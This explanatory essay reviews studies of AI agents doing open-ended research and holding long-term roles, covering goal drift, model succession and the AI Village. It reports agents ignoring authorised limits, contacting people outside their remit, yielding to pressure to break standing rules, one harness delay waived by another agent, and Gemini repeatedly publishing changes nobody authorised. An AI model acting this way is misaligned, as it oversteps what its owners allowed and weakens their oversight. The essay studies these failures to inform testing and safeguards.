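Research tests another part of management, because the researcher must choose what to try and decide when the answer is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

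The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, including a one-day extension. Each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus credits for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People intervened three times: to fix a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline and to ask for clearer writing.

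The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They liked the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. The agents' first ideas resembled the ones the original researchers had started with, but the projects went wrong in the choices that followed.

The agent working on personalities planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. The harness was supposed to prevent this by delaying the writing for 48 hours, but it let another agent waive the delay by judging the exploration sufficient. The agent working on tables settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

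The agents also gave up their most ambitious ideas after small experiments, which can easily miss a real effect. If an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting that a good idea works, an agent that drops any idea after one failure will discard a good idea 70% of the time, and three good ideas in a row 34% of the time. Because the agents started with their boldest hypotheses, this habit left them with the weakest ones. The agent working on tables tested a few signals from inside the model, found nothing and concluded that no such signal would help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

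Criticism didn't fix the projects. Each agent could send its paper to another agent that saw only the finished text, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It noted many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

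When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, nearly all of these failures recurred, so one bad harness probably didn't cause them. The pattern surprised some of their collaborators. Before the trial, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Their median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper was 30%.

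The length of the projects could explain the rejections, even if agents have no special weakness at open-ended work. The original researchers spent months on their papers. For an agent with a 27-hour time horizon and the usual slope, METR's curve gives a 7% chance of completing a task that takes three work-months. That agent would fail both of two such tasks 86% of the time, even if the tasks were fully checkable. The trial also did not compare the agents with people given six days to answer the same questions. The agents stopped with money left and serious criticism unanswered, which is better evidence of poor judgement than the rejections are.

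Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, tested whether models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

This suggests that a reliable score isn't enough to make a task easy for an agent. On METR's optimisation tasks, an agent can make a small change, see whether the score improves and continue from there. But a new method may need several changes that don't improve the score until they are all in place.

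Kinniment and colleagues had models score philosophical arguments and design evaluations. The models scored the arguments worse than people did, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if an evaluation can be competently designed without giving METR any information it needs.

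### Is open-ended work falling further behind?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research measure the checkable part. All three also worked on the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, whose paper argues that an agent can't choose good hypotheses or recognise that it should start over just by improving a score in small steps.

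The contrary view is that judgement is improving too, but with a lag. METR's ratings of evaluation design support this, as do some OpenAI researchers, although their colleagues mostly credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. iXBT reports that specialists who work on the initial stage of model training had developed some solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another still felt better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

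METR's study of Anthropic also bears on this dispute. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the estimated doubling in the pace of progress as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without people. He stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. If poor judgement firmly limited research, one might expect METR to have seen it.

However, research can speed up without agents having good judgement or improving it, if people choose the experiments and agents carry them out much faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the study measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much.

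Part of the disagreement depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose time horizons double every four months for both kinds of work, but open-ended work is a year behind:

| | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | 2 hours | 14 hours | 8 to 1 |
| A year from now | 128 hours | 16 hours | 112 hours | 8 to 1 |

Open-ended work is still exactly one year behind checkable tasks, even though the difference in hours grows eightfold. Both can be true as long as the ratio between the two time horizons stays constant. In that case, agents should be able to plan the projects they fail at today after a predictable wait. A rising ratio would mean that practice on checkable tasks does little for judgement.

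The existing data show that agents are worse at open-ended work, but not whether the ratio is rising. Most of these trials tested one generation of models once. METR's ratings compare two years, but they are broad categories that can't be converted into hours. OpenAI's success rates on assigned tasks have also risen, but those tasks leave out most of the decisions about what to work on.

To measure the ratio, researchers would need to give each new generation of models similar open-ended projects, along with checkable tasks that take people equally long. The grades would be more reliable if reviewers didn't know which papers came from agents. Skilled people should attempt the same projects within the same limits, since they might also fail with a six-day deadline. Grading papers on a scale would show progress from terrible to mediocre, which a count of acceptances would miss.

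Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their trial with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Two papers per model are too few, because an agent that succeeds half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time. With 20 papers, the model credits alone would cost up to $60,000 for each agent, and each paper would need an expert willing to spend days reviewing it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

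## Holding a role for years

Unlike a project, which ends on delivery, a role continues until someone changes or ends it. Suppose the company in the accounts example keeps its agent for five years, with the standing instruction "keep accurate books and pay suppliers on time". In the second year, the agent has to honour an instalment plan that the owner agreed in the first. In the third, a new tax rule makes one of its procedures unlawful, so it has to find another way to do that work. In the fourth, a tax inspector asks why it recorded a new boiler as a repair three years earlier. By then nobody has repeated the instruction for years, and the agent has to work out what "on time" means when the company is short of cash.

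Tests of long tasks rarely include policy changes, expired credentials, late results or tasks that the agent should cancel. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends adding them. The score would then cover whether the agent forgets obligations and whether it asks for permission again when it should.

### What counts as goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In a role, the original objective can be the wrong standard, because the owner may change it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) instead bases the judgment on whether anyone with the authority approved the change. An agent fixing a login bug is still doing its job if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it moves on to unrelated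 database work. Many cases are less clear, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation.

An agent may depart from its mandate because it forgets the goal, interprets it differently or gives in to pressure. Reminding the agent of its goal helps only in the first case.

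### Forgetting the goal

The newest agents rarely stray from their goal within a single project. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from detailed written descriptions. A build typically took several hours and about a thousand model calls, and the harness compacted the context several times. A language model judged samples of the agents' actions and found that 100% of GPT-6 Astra's served the assigned goal, as did 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's.

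Agents sometimes departed from their own plans. On the largest games, the share of Sol's actions that followed its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. Most of the other actions still served the goal, typically because the project had gained approved features since Sol wrote the plan. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan.

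These builds lasted hours and had descriptions thousands of words long, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent would follow a one-sentence mandate after three years. An agent can also remember a goal but lose track of what it refers to, which *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls "binding drift". The bookkeeping agent might remember that one customer pays in instalments but confuse that customer with another. A note on the customer's account would help, but repeating the goal wouldn't.

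### Reinterpreting the goal

A vague mandate leaves an agent more room to reinterpret it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put a small business's agent under sustained pressure while it chose people to email. The agent contacted people outside its remit in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated a specific purpose, and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague, with the same model, data and pressure. Even with a specific purpose, every run included at least one search that ignored an authorised limit. An owner who checked only the sent emails would have missed most of these warning signs.

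Agents may also reduce a broad goal to the part with a clear finish, but most of the work in a long-term role has no clear finish. In the AI Village, the charity AI Digest gives a group of agents their own computers and open-ended goals. In November 2025 it told them to start a newsletter on Substack and "join the blogosphere". *The best lack all conviction* reports that the agents started their newsletters but tried less consistently to join the blogosphere.

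### Yielding to pressure

Arike and colleagues tested resistance to pressure with a simulated investment fund. An agent trades shares for a series of quarters with one assigned goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles argue for another, such as cutting carbon emissions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured drift at each step *t* as:

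drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*G*ₜ − *C*ₜ) / *B*ₜ

Here *G* is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, *C* is the money in shares that fit the competing one, and *B* is the total budget. An agent with £70 million of its £100 million in the right shares and the rest in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 using a slightly different score, also from 0 to 1. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only profit and ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift. Menon and colleagues gave similarly explicit instructions to newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters.

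Agents had more trouble in another version, where they pursued a temporary goal until the fund reached a target and then had to return to their main one. The older models drifted more after longer temporary phases. They were also worse at selling shares left over from the temporary goal than at buying the right new ones. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the models drifted much less. This suggests but doesn't establish that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier actions. After years in a role, an agent would have a long pattern to continue. If the owner told the bookkeeping agent to stop offering credit, it might refuse new requests but leave the old credit limits in place.

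Pressure to break a rule is more effective when it appeals to something the model was trained to value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a standing rule, then placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. In one test, the rule favoured speed over an extra security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it in that test but gave in to comments about security or privacy in others. The models mostly resisted pressure towards less security.

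Some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or regulators, so a conscientious employee might have hesitated too. But an employee could take the conflict to a manager. An agent in a long-term role needs a similar way to question a rule without obeying it blindly or dropping it.

### What a successor inherits

Even an agent that never drifted would change over five years, because its model would be replaced. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of release. An owner who adopted each model at release and kept it until retirement would use four or five models in five years, while one who upgraded every four months would use 15.

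| What the successor receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Files and notes | The new model misreads them or trusts an old mistake |
| Procedures | It follows the wording but misses what the old model inferred |
| Permissions | They expire, or they pass to a model that nobody has approved for them |
| Unfinished promises | Nobody recorded them, so the successor breaks them |

The successor doesn't receive the old model's judgement, style or undocumented habits. Suppose the old model always asked the owner before pressing a regular customer for payment, although no instruction required it. If each replacement has a 5% chance of ending this habit, the habit has an 81% chance of surviving four replacements and a 49% chance of surviving 14. The owner may not learn about the habit until it stops and a customer complains.

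The same written instructions can also have different effects when the model changes. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company behind Tursio, a search application for businesses, had to rewrite its prompts for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had warned in its guide that the model followed instructions more closely and inferred fewer unstated rules than earlier models. The company also built a set of tests for future model changes.

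The format of the notes matters too. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested transfers between two small open models, using 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* that records with fixed fields transferred reliably in this test. With condensed free-text notes, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced the other. A promise should therefore be safer in a record with separate fields for the customer, the amount, the date and the person who agreed to it than in a paragraph of notes.

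A stronger model that takes over a role may continue its predecessor's drift. Menon and colleagues gave newer models the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its assigned goal for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

The record can also lead an agent to keep pursuing a goal that its owner has abandoned. When the researchers reversed the goal in the standing instructions without mentioning the change in the conversation, Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too, unless it reasoned before acting. A handover should therefore state which parts of the record no longer apply.

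### Testing a new model before it takes over

A newer model can be better on average and still fail at things the old one did well. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine of its comparisons between commercial models and their successors. Even when the average score rose, the successor did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the test items. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search, and found a regression rate of 22.6% for the upgrade from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0.

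Kang and colleagues tested whether an agent's files keep its behaviour the same when the model changes. They gave three open models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. The models then faced 96 multiple-choice cases that required following a rule. Most cases also included pressure to break it. Each model went through the cases several times under four conditions, for 5,760 runs in total.

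| Model | Followed the rule | Effect of the description and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant, so the same files can guide one model and have almost no effect on another. Replacing Gemma with GLM would more than double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Replacing DeepSeek with GLM made no clear difference. None of the agents measurably improved when told that their model had changed but their values had not.

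Before each case, every model promised strong compliance. An owner who only asked the new agent whether it would follow the rules would have noticed nothing. Kang and colleagues' method suggests a better check:

1. Run the old model twice on the same cases to see how much its behaviour varies by chance.
2. Run the new model on those cases with the same files, including some cases in which people press it to break a rule.
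3. Compare the actions of the two models, and investigate any difference larger than the old model's own variation.

An owner would need about 600 independent cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 2.9% to 6.2%. Detecting a rise in rare but serious mistakes would require far more.

The owner also has to know that the model has changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change controls can miss a provider's update because nobody inside the institution made the change. It recommends suspending the agent until the new version passes its tests. But passing the same tests each time may not be enough. A Redwood Research post discusses the hypothesis that an AI system that starts out aligned with people's intentions will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment using fixed but unreliable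 measures, though its author doesn't think this always happens. In a long-term role, the risk is that faults the tests can't detect build up from one model to the next.

### What agents can borrow from human institutions

Human institutions also have to outlast everyone who works in them. Many of their methods could work for agents, but some depend on people having something to lose.

| Method | How well it transfers to agents |
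|---|---|
| Records | Well, because agents can document every decision cheaply |
| Handover | Partly, because the old and new models can work side by side but can't pass on unwritten judgement |
| Audit | Well, if the auditor checks bank statements and contracts as well as the agent's notes |
| Divided authority | Well, if the second decision-maker doesn't share the first one's mistakes |
| Personal liability | Poorly, because an agent has no money, licence or freedom to lose |
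| Reputation | Poorly, because a model's good record says little about its successor |

The AI Village already divides authority between agents and people. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents need a person's approval before they contact strangers. The organisers introduced this rule because agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be to recipients.

An agent is harder to hold accountable over several years than a person. An accountant who signs false accounts can lose their licence or go to prison, even after changing jobs, so they have a reason to care what an inspector will find in four years. Replacing a model doesn't punish it in this way, so the people and companies behind the agent have to take responsibility. They need to decide in advance who will answer for a decision after both the model and the employee who supervised it have gone.

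Agents have one advantage over former employees here. If the owner has kept the full record and the old model is still available, an investigator can rerun the boiler decision with the same information, then change one fact and see how the result changes. Once the provider retires the model, its successor can only offer an explanation based on the record, much as a new employee would.

### The longest documented deployments

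The longest well-documented run of a single agent has lasted 19 months. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* shows that the agent joined the AI Village on 24 April 2025 and was still working on 21 November 2026. By then it had been active for 2,038 hours, about a year of full-time work for a person. Companies may have run agents for longer without publishing the details.

According to Binksmith, the Village runs for four hours each weekday, and the agents save what they want to remember between sessions. They usually receive a new goal every Monday, which is repeated in their instructions. The organisers also send one to four steering messages in a typical week. Gemini has therefore kept its memory for 19 months but has never had to follow a single goal for that long without reminders.

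An agent doesn't need to stay active for much longer stretches to hold a role. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents that spend most of their time asleep while they wait for replies or scheduled tasks. Saved data and schedules survive a restart, but timers held only in the running program are lost, so an agent that relied on one to send an invoice in three months could miss the date. AI Council's *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight* (2026), a talk from the coding company Factory, instead describes a system that divides long software projects among agents, each with a fresh context.

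Gemini's time in the AI Village shows how a lasting memory can preserve a mistake. In 2025 it repeatedly misclicked and recorded the results in its memory as computer faults. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* suggests that these notes led it to expect more faults. By June 2026 it had spent weeks convinced that an enemy was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the other agents persuaded it in one afternoon to run network tests, which disproved the idea. It withdrew the claim, but according to its profile, the retraction didn't last. The Village has only one copy of each agent, so nobody knows whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same belief.

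Gemini also struggled with a narrow role. In November 2026 its job was to publish changes to a shared project only when explicitly authorised. According to the profile, it reviewed and published changes that nobody had assigned to it, apologised when told to stop, and did it again. A language model wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors, but the agent's activity log for 21 November lists five sessions of "proactive" reviews within an hour.

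These failures may be weak evidence about current models. Tekofsky reports that the older model o3 often abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 hadn't done so by the end of 2025. Long deployments of a single model always have this limitation, because an agent that has run for 19 months must use a model at least that old.

Newer models can run simulations that cover more time. Sixty-four quarters of Arike and colleagues' trading simulation represent 16 years, yet the record is only about 90,000 tokens and fits in one context window. But the provider never retires the model in the simulation, so a simulated year can test whether an agent remembers an old promise, but not whether its owner will notice when an update changes how the agent interprets it. The AI Village will reach its fifth year of real time in April 2030, if it is still running.
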